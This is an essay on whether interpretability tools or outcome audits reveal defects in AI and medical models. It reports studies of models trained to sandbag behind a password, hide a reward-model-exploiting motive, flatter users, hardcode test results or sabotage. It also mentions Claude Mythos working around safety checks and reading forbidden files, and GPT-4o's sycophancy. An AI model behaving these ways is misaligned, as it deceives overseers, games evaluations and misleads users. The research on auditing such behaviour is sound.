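Columns in a hospital table, such as age or temperature, have meaning because someone chose to record them, but a single pixel means almost nothing alone. An additive model of photographs would need a curve for how each pixel's brightness affects the chance that the picture shows a cat, and these curves would be useless if the cat were in a different position. Words have more meaning than pixels, but their effect depends heavily on other words, often on many at once, so adding interactions between pairs of words to the model would not be enough.

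Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage with images and proposes making part of the network readable. In one design, the network compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. The comparisons determine the answer, so the explanation is faithful, but it is incomplete. Many layers of ordinary neurons determine what counts as a resemblance, and a reader can't see why the network rates two throats as similar.

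### When there are thousands of curves

An additive model can have too many terms to read. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission used 3,956 facts about each patient and had 4,456 terms. At a minute per term, a doctor would need about 74 hours to read them all. The researchers admit that experts can't examine so many terms carefully, and their paper discusses only three patients.

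They recommend sorting the terms, of which fewer than 100 usually matter for any one patient. The model gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, mainly because of 40 earlier stays in hospital, including 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. This explains the one prediction clearly, but the meaning of each term's curve on its own is less clear, because the four terms count many of the same stays. Removing one of them and retraining the model would change the others.

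Sorting a model's terms by average importance can also hide a fault, because a term that affects one patient in 10,000 will appear near the bottom of the list. It would rank higher if the terms were sorted by their largest effect on any patient.

The long model therefore fails Lipton's test of simulatability, since nobody can grasp all of it at once. But a reader can still check each term separately, which is an advantage over a neural network. A program could pick out every disease that appears to lower the risk, and a doctor could review that list in an afternoon. This would catch faults like the asthma one, if somebody thought to look for them.

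### Language models with few connections

Researchers have tried to give language models a similar advantage by limiting how many parts can affect each other. In the best-known attempt, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron can respond to only a few others.

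Training begins with an ordinary network. After each step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average activations. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

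The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where that value determines which mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and the model writes two brackets if the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets among 10 fragments of text give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 fragments, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one.

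Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit before anybody had seen it in the outputs. When they tried long lists on the complete model, it failed as predicted. Models of similar ability that had not been built to be readable failed in the same way.

These were easy cases, however. The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217.

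### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit may also misrepresent how the model works. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, again found smaller circuits in sparse models on most tasks. But the same search also found a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task, writing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had never learned this task, so the search had assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

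In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences about a man and a woman. Many of those circuits got nearly every sentence about two men or two women wrong, probably because they chose the opposite of the second person's gender. The complete model got 81% of these sentences right, so it was not following that rule.

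The replication set unused parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. The replication's author blames the search rather than the sparse models. The bracket circuit has stronger support because it correctly predicted how the whole model would behave.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for about 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 10% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still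 have no short description that works.

### The price of readability

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, while a sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros. The researchers think this method will never produce a leading model.

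They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. That limit still held a year later, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained larger networks, with about 416 million weights, to suggest steps in mathematical proofs, but its sparsest version set 90% of them to zero, leaving about 42 million.

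When Gao and colleagues made a network wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to read. They hope to build readable models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, and look in them for mechanisms that larger models share. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with a way to translate between the two sets of activations. In an early test, changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model switch marks too.

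Other restrictions have smaller drawbacks. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) did not limit the connections in a small model but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell which passages activated it 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would score 50%. The readable model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one. It had only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories, so it is unknown how many extra neurons a large model would need.

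The largest attempt at a readable model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion weights, but only its last step is readable. Guide Labs describes it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). Before choosing a word, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum of concepts plus a remainder. Some of the concepts come from a list of more than 33,000 that people can understand. Each concept then adds a definite amount to the score of each possible word, much as age and fever add to a patient's risk.

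In the company's experiments, this restriction raised the model's error slightly, and the increase did not grow with model size. Larger models also passed more of each prediction through the concepts. These results are evidence against the claim that bigger models must be harder to explain, but they concern only the part of the model that the company designed to be readable. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests, while six ordinary models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages from 48.2 to 67.3.

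Guide Labs acknowledges that Steerling-8B is not fully transparent. An engineer can see that the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" made the word "olive" more likely, and can find which words in the prompt mattered. But the steps from those words to the concept still happen inside an ordinary transformer.

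## Finding defects by looking inside the model

People can sometimes find a defect by looking inside a model they only partly understand, just as a plumber can find a cracked pipe without understanding the whole heating system. So even if designers can't fully explain a large model, it doesn't follow that measuring outcomes is the only way to find its defects. In the pneumonia project, one readable rule was enough to expose the fault about asthma, and Gao and colleagues predicted a mistake with brackets from a circuit that covered a tiny part of what their model did. But both cases involved models built to be readable, so they don't show how much an auditor can find in an ordinary large model.

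That depends on what the auditor is trying to do. To confirm a suspected defect, the auditor has to test for one thing. To discover an unsuspected defect, the auditor has to search, but can stop after finding one. To show that a model has no defects, the auditor has to account for everything the model might do, and the hidden premise is plausible only in this last case.

### Testing for a suspected fault

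An auditor who knows which property to look for can train a probe to detect it in the model's activations, using examples with and without that property.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well ordinary probes and detectors based on sparse autoencoders spotted requests from users who wanted to do harm, including requests wrapped in a jailbreak. To make the task harder, they turned some harmful-looking requests into innocent ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on four jailbreaks and tested them on two others.

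They had expected the autoencoders to do well on the new jailbreaks, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its examples. The results were disappointing:

- Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks.
- A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't even fit its own training examples.
- A detector that used about 20 features fitted those examples but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks.
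- Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Ordinary probes also did worse on new jailbreaks when applied to the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the originals, suggesting that the autoencoder had discarded information they needed. The team lowered the priority of autoencoder research and speculated that the field had invested too much in it.

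This result is evidence against autoencoders but not against looking inside models, because a probe also reads activations. It is only indirect evidence about defects, because harmful intent is a property of the user's message, not a fault in the model. The researchers also had about 4,000 labelled examples to train on, and nobody has such examples for a fault that hasn't been discovered.

Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Smith and colleagues had a small success with discovery when their autoencoders revealed that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could therefore have scored well by relying on punctuation. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for misleading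 patterns and poor-quality data and got similar results with simpler tools.

### When somebody tries to fool the auditors

Probes were much less dependable in an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute and others. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. One team trained five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to set off false alarms.

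The auditors knew what they were looking for and had 160 hours to find it, using conversations, special prompts and probes for deception. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and flagging all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got by flagging all five.

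A probe had correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but double negatives also triggered alarms, and the auditors couldn't tell which readings to trust. Their best method was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test. This restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

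This was a harsh test because people had trained the models specifically to defeat the auditors, and accidental faults may be easier to spot. One team's results can't establish how often such methods succeed. But the exercise shows that a probe that works well on ordinary examples may fail when a model has learned behavior that interferes with the probe.

### A model with a secret motive

An auditor can't train a probe for a fault that nobody has thought of. To test whether people could find such a fault, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind exercise in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had deliberately corrupted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks's team planted the fault.

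The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about an imaginary research paper from Oxford. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. One preference was for recipes with chocolate, and another was against advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, auditors had to find both the odd behaviour and the motive behind it, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their errors.

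*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors succeeded. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the exercise. Another was to make the model write the user's next message, where it might reveal things it had learned to hide in its own replies.

The exercise is good evidence that auditors can find a hidden defect before anyone uses the model. It is weaker evidence that they have to look inside the model, because the training data contained documents that described the defect, and searching those data was a strong alternative to using the autoencoders.

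People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent to play the auditor. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that the agent found the motive in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and the success rate rose to 42% when researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings. These figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had used the same corrupted model to develop it.

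Both the internal tools and a search of the training data were important to the agent's success. In one case, the internal tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then asked the model for advice about a trip to Switzerland, and the model told it to pack bottled water, which confirmed the suspicion.

Agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same invented documents as the model but failed with one trained without them. The first autoencoder may have done little more than help the agents search the training data, which would make autoencoders much less useful for finding a fault that no document describes.

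Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried a tool that puts activations into words using two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a short description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding the activation accurately, so the description has to carry information about it.

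Agents with this tool could find the secret motive without access to the training data, while an autoencoder trained on general text didn't help. Some descriptions named the invented Oxford study. The documents about it were not in the data used to train the tool, but both halves of the tool began as copies of the corrupted model, so they had already learned about the study.

The tool has other weaknesses. It missed the motive when the researchers trained it on a later layer of the model, and it didn't help agents find many more of the odd habits. Its output can also include false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, it may wrongly state that the text mentions a particular king. The researchers trust themes that recur across neighbouring words more than single details.

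### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

One corrupted model is a narrow basis for judging tools, so Sheshadri and colleagues made 56. They trained each copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They planted each habit with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

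An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its habit. The audit counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Agents that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Here is how some additional tools changed that:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Gives the model many unfinished texts to continue | No | 58.0% |
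| Has the model write many messages as the user | No | 53.2% |
| Supplies the opening words of many replies | No | 51.6% |
| Changes activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because it often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on false leads. Other internal tools did better on some models. The five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their habit from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points.

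Autoencoders did help find a model's habit of criticising laws on AI. In one set of 16 attempts, an agent that could only chat with the model found the habit once, while an agent with an autoencoder found it eight times, because it used features about regulation and governance to decide what to ask. But supplying the opening words of many replies found the habit 15 times out of 16.

Even useful clues didn't always lead the agents to the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The autoencoder found features connected with programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. This may be partly because they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have overtaken. A better auditor might get more out of the same clues.

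The benchmark is strong evidence that auditors can discover defects without waiting for outcomes, but the best methods in it used only the models' inputs and outputs. The benchmark also makes discovery look easier than it is, because a grader who knew the answer picked the right guess out of ten. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and didn't flag either of two harmless models. This is reassuring about models that don't hide their sabotage, but it provides little evidence about ones that take care to behave well during an audit.

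### Planted faults and natural ones

All these exercises use faults that researchers planted, usually by training a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. Such faults may be unusually easy to see from inside. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 small models. ("Model organisms" are models that researchers give a fault in order to study it, as biologists do with mice.)

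The planted habits were harmless: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The researchers planted them using seven training methods, which they adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The habits were still much easier to detect in some models than in others. They were often hardest to detect when the researchers had mixed the relevant examples into the model's original training, which is closer to how a real fault might arise.

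A tool's effect can also depend on the fault, so its score on one planted fault is a poor guide to how it will do on another. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI agent audited 163 models with biases planted in a medical setting. All three internal tools helped the agent find biases about race, but one of them, which changes the model's activations, made biases about age harder to find.

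A few of the researchers behind the tool that puts activations into words have since tested it on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd responses to real users' requests and looked for their causes by editing the requests. For example, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misread a short piece of code that picks a random whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, the model gave the range as 2 to 9. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min" and had the values 10 and 2. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

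An AI agent then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and sometimes it could also use one of three tools that read activations, including autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two models under study and three families of AI agent.

The researchers have a plausible explanation for why the same tools do better on planted faults. A planted fault can show up as a concept unrelated to the task, such as submarines when the model is writing about a cake. In the coding example, the names "max" and "min" were in the request, so finding them in the activations was unsurprising. The auditor needed to know that they *caused* the mistake. The tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated the right kind of cause in only 0.6% of the cases in which an edit mattered.

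This is the best evidence that current tools add little when auditors investigate natural behaviour, but it has limits. The agent could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment it had to predict. The researchers also didn't test circuit tracing or studying the weights, which might do better. And all the behaviours had causes that editing the request could reveal, which might not be true of a hidden motive.

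### Internal evidence in decisions about release

Developers already use tools that examine a model's internals when deciding whether it is ready for release. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers investigated why early versions sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

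The developers had already noticed the symptom, so the internal evidence helped them find the cause of a known defect and didn't reveal a new one. The evidence may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others from the same study to Claude Opus, without giving the causes, and it could guess each cause that the tool had suggested. But guessing a cause after the fact is easier than finding it during an audit, when nobody knows which guess to pursue.

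Internal tools have a clearer advantage when a model doesn't write down the relevant information. In seven of the 16 tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions suggested that it suspected one in more than 5% of transcripts. For comparison, the descriptions flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The figures can be used to compare tests but can't show how strongly the model suspected anything, because nobody knows the true level of suspicion.

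Anthropic now reports such evidence in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) summarises the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with internal tools reviews transcripts of the audit, and a judge scores each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the model's suspicion of a test to a choice it made. Such scores went to 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how, or how much, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the rest of the audit.

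Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 places its analysis of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the assessment is. The concrete faults in the card's summary came from observing the model's behaviour. For example, monitoring within Anthropic caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks, and an outside tester saw it exploit a weakness to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. So far, evidence from inside models has mostly helped developers interpret their other tests.

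### Showing that there is no defect

When an audit finds nothing wrong with a model, how confident a company can be that nothing is wrong depends on how often the audit misses faults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and an audit finds 58% of these faults, the best rate in *AuditBench*, without raising any false alarms. It will catch 58 models and pass 942, of which 42 have a fault. A model that passes therefore has about a 4.5% chance of having a fault, down from 10% before the audit.

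Audits of the hardest models in the benchmark succeeded 22% of the time on average. If a model has a 10% chance of having a defect, passing an audit with that success rate lowers the chance to 8%. Even this reduction assumes that natural defects are as easy to find as planted ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that it is "very unlikely" that a model's aims conflict with its makers' in a way that is severe, unknown and affects its behaviour everywhere. Its evidence includes experience with earlier models, an examination of the training and the results of the audit. For severe conflicts that appear only in certain situations, the report claims only that the expected harm is low, and it acknowledges that such conflicts may be more harmful and harder to find than the company expects.

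Some people hope that better tools for looking inside models will bring us closer to certainty, because a deceptive model can give testers the answers they want but would struggle to fake its own internal computation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to believe that this made interpretability a realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, but in May 2025 he argued against that view.

Nanda accepted that a model could fool behavioural tests but thought people were holding interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, and may miss features that overlap with others. Researchers can find evidence of a deceptive mechanism, but if they find none, they can't be sure they didn't overlook one. More generally, Nanda doubted that anybody could be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in situations nobody can predict.

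His claim concerned systems far more intelligent than people, and by high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He was unsure of the forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might achieve a breakthrough. He also thought imperfect methods were worth having, especially in combination.

How much combining methods helps depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal one each miss 20% of faults. Together they miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their failures are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same faults. Nanda hoped that internal evidence would often be right where behavioural tests were wrong. The auditing exercises partly support this, because different tools found different habits, but nobody has measured how often the methods miss the same natural faults.

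### Pragmatic and ambitious research

Smith and colleagues distinguish two aims for interpretability. The ambitious aim is to recover the true account of what a model computes. The pragmatic aim is to understand the model well enough to do something useful, such as track down a fault, and to check that simpler methods can't do it equally well. Google DeepMind's team publicly adopted the pragmatic aim in December 2025.

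The pragmatic approach exposed the weakness of autoencoders by leading researchers to compare them with ordinary probes. For years, researchers had judged autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations and how sensible their features looked. But the approach could also lead researchers to drop a method that becomes useful only when it is nearly finished. A complete wiring diagram of a building might help an electrician find a fault faster than flipping switches would, even though half the diagram may not.

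Defenders of the ambitious aim made several replies to Nanda. One was that much of the value of taking models apart lies in clarifying concepts such as "goal" and "deception", which would help people decide what to look for. Another was that someone who knew in detail how a model produces intelligent behaviour could build a new one from parts they understood, though the person who suggested this accepted that it was a long way off.

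A third reply addressed the risk of missing something. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden there. They wouldn't have to prove that the remaining 0.1% was harmless. Nanda objected that a part with a reassuring label might still carry information the label doesn't cover. He also doubted that researchers could reach 99.9%.

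Running only the parts of a model that people understand is still a long way from practical. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran a small language model on only the pieces of its weights that their method marked as needed, it performed no better than it had much earlier in its training. A company that tried this today would have to accept a similar or larger drop in performance.

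## What measuring outcomes after deployment reveals

Developers who can't rule out defects by looking inside a model can still run an outcome audit, which judges the model by the measured results of its use. A bank whose model decides who gets a loan might collect a year of decisions, find out which borrowers repaid, and check whether self-employed borrowers repaid at the same rate as others with the same score.

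Testing before release differs from measuring outcomes because the testers choose the cases. Before launching GPT-5, for example, OpenAI had outside groups examine the model's capacity for deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Continuous monitoring happens during use, but it is meant to catch trouble quickly. A program at the bank might count refusals every day and alert someone if the number jumped, before anyone knew whether the refusals were mistakes.

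### The comparison with medicines

Some researchers think good results are enough to justify using a system that nobody understands. Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat in 2025 that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. Kapoor warns against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people can't responsibly use or regulate a system unless they fully understand its internals. Some effective safeguards, such as filters that check a model's answers, work without anyone examining the model's internals.

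The philosopher Alex John London made a medical version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure how lithium steadies people's moods. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Doctors may rely on a medicine that nobody can explain if careful trials show that it does more good than harm.
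2. People can measure the results of a learned model just as carefully.
3. So people may rely on a model that nobody can explain if its measured results are good.

The first premise is hard to deny, but the second is often false. Aspirin tablets contain the same compound they did in 1899, so old evidence about aspirin still applies. But developers change their models every few months, sometimes without changing the name, and results for one version may not apply to the next.

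Controlled trials of models are also rare. In a randomised trial, researchers give a medicine to patients chosen at random, so a large difference between them and the other patients is probably due to the medicine. Technology companies run many randomised experiments, called A/B tests, but these usually measure whether users like a product and rarely whether it harms them. A medicine also has a limited list of approved uses, while people ask a chatbot about almost anything, so a trial of its medical advice would reveal little about the code it writes.

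Medicine also shows why people look for mechanisms even when they have good trials. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane found that aspirin blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain but also protect the stomach. This explained why aspirin can cause stomach bleeding, and later work on the same mechanism helped chemists design Vioxx, a painkiller that was easier on the stomach. But Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks, a danger the chemists had missed.

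The comparison with medicines works best for a model that stays the same and has one job with a clear result. Hospitals use many models of this kind.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so many use commercial algorithms to pick the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large teaching hospital. They had risk scores and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

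They compared the health of Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. But at the hospital's cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

The fault arose because the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost the health system in the coming year. It didn't use race as an input, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care and so received less of it.

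Suppose patients with five conditions cost $10,000 a year if they are white and $8,200 if they are Black, and the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000. An algorithm that predicts every cost perfectly will accept all the white patients with five conditions and none of the Black ones. No test of how well it predicts costs could expose this. Obermeyer and colleagues found this kind of fault in a real algorithm because they measured how ill the patients were.

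To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the result in its own records of 3.7 million patients. In total, Black patients in those records had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result came from past records, so it doesn't show how much the change helped patients.

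Nobody had to interpret the algorithm's weights to find or repair this defect. Even without measured outcomes, anyone who knew that the algorithm predicted cost, and that Black patients often receive less care, could have suspected the fault before a hospital used it. Obermeyer and other researchers later turned this reasoning into a routine check in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which tells organisations to write down what an algorithm ought to predict and compare that with what it does predict.

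In October 2019 New York's health and financial regulators responded to the findings with a letter asking UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to stop using the tool unless it could show that the tool didn't discriminate. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that requires many hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by such tools.

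### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient is at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 on the ranking measure used for the pneumonia models, on which random guessing scores 0.5.

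*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

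Part of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers disagreed about what counts as sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. As with the health-risk algorithm, the audit's result depended on what the auditors chose to measure.

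This model was opaque because Epic kept it proprietary, not because it was complex; it was only a logistic regression. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well partly by relying on those suspicions. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this input among the likely reasons for the poor performance. A doctor who had seen the list of inputs could have raised the concern before the model was used.

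Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the first, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each, they worked out how high the alarm level could be set if the model was to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Ranking score | Alarm level (out of 100) | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
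|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 in the same four health systems. The second version was harder to interpret but scored higher in all four, which nobody could have established without measuring results.

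The table also shows why a hospital can't rely on results from elsewhere. If Michigan adopted Emory's alarm level of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even at the right level, false alarms are common. Of 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 would develop sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them, along with 163 patients who would not develop it. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

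Finding a defect doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the new alarms reduce deaths.

### Faces that the companies had not tested

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three programs, already on sale, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They found a defect that the programs' makers had missed or ignored. The test was not a pure outcome audit, because they chose the photographs instead of measuring results for real customers.

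Buolamwini and Gebru used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by skin tone as well as gender. Overall, the programs were right between 88% and 94% of the time. These averages hid large differences. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the same products:

| Company | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 study | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 study | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2019 study |
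|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Developers could have missed the problem because the standard test photo collections contained few people with dark skin. In two well-known collections, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned. The auditors needed only black-box access to find the fault, but they couldn't use it to determine what inside the programs had caused it.

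The improvements were quick, but they may have been limited to the companies the first study named. The second study also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not, and they misclassified 31% and 23% of the darker-skinned women, respectively. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in 2020. In 2022, Microsoft announced it would withdraw features that guess attributes such as gender and age. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had long tested face recognition programs, published a large study of differences between demographic groups in 2019.

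### The model that flattered its users

Measured outcomes can also encourage a defect. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised terrible business ideas and applauded people for stopping their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) what had gone wrong. The update had done well in standard tests before release, and users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to release the update.

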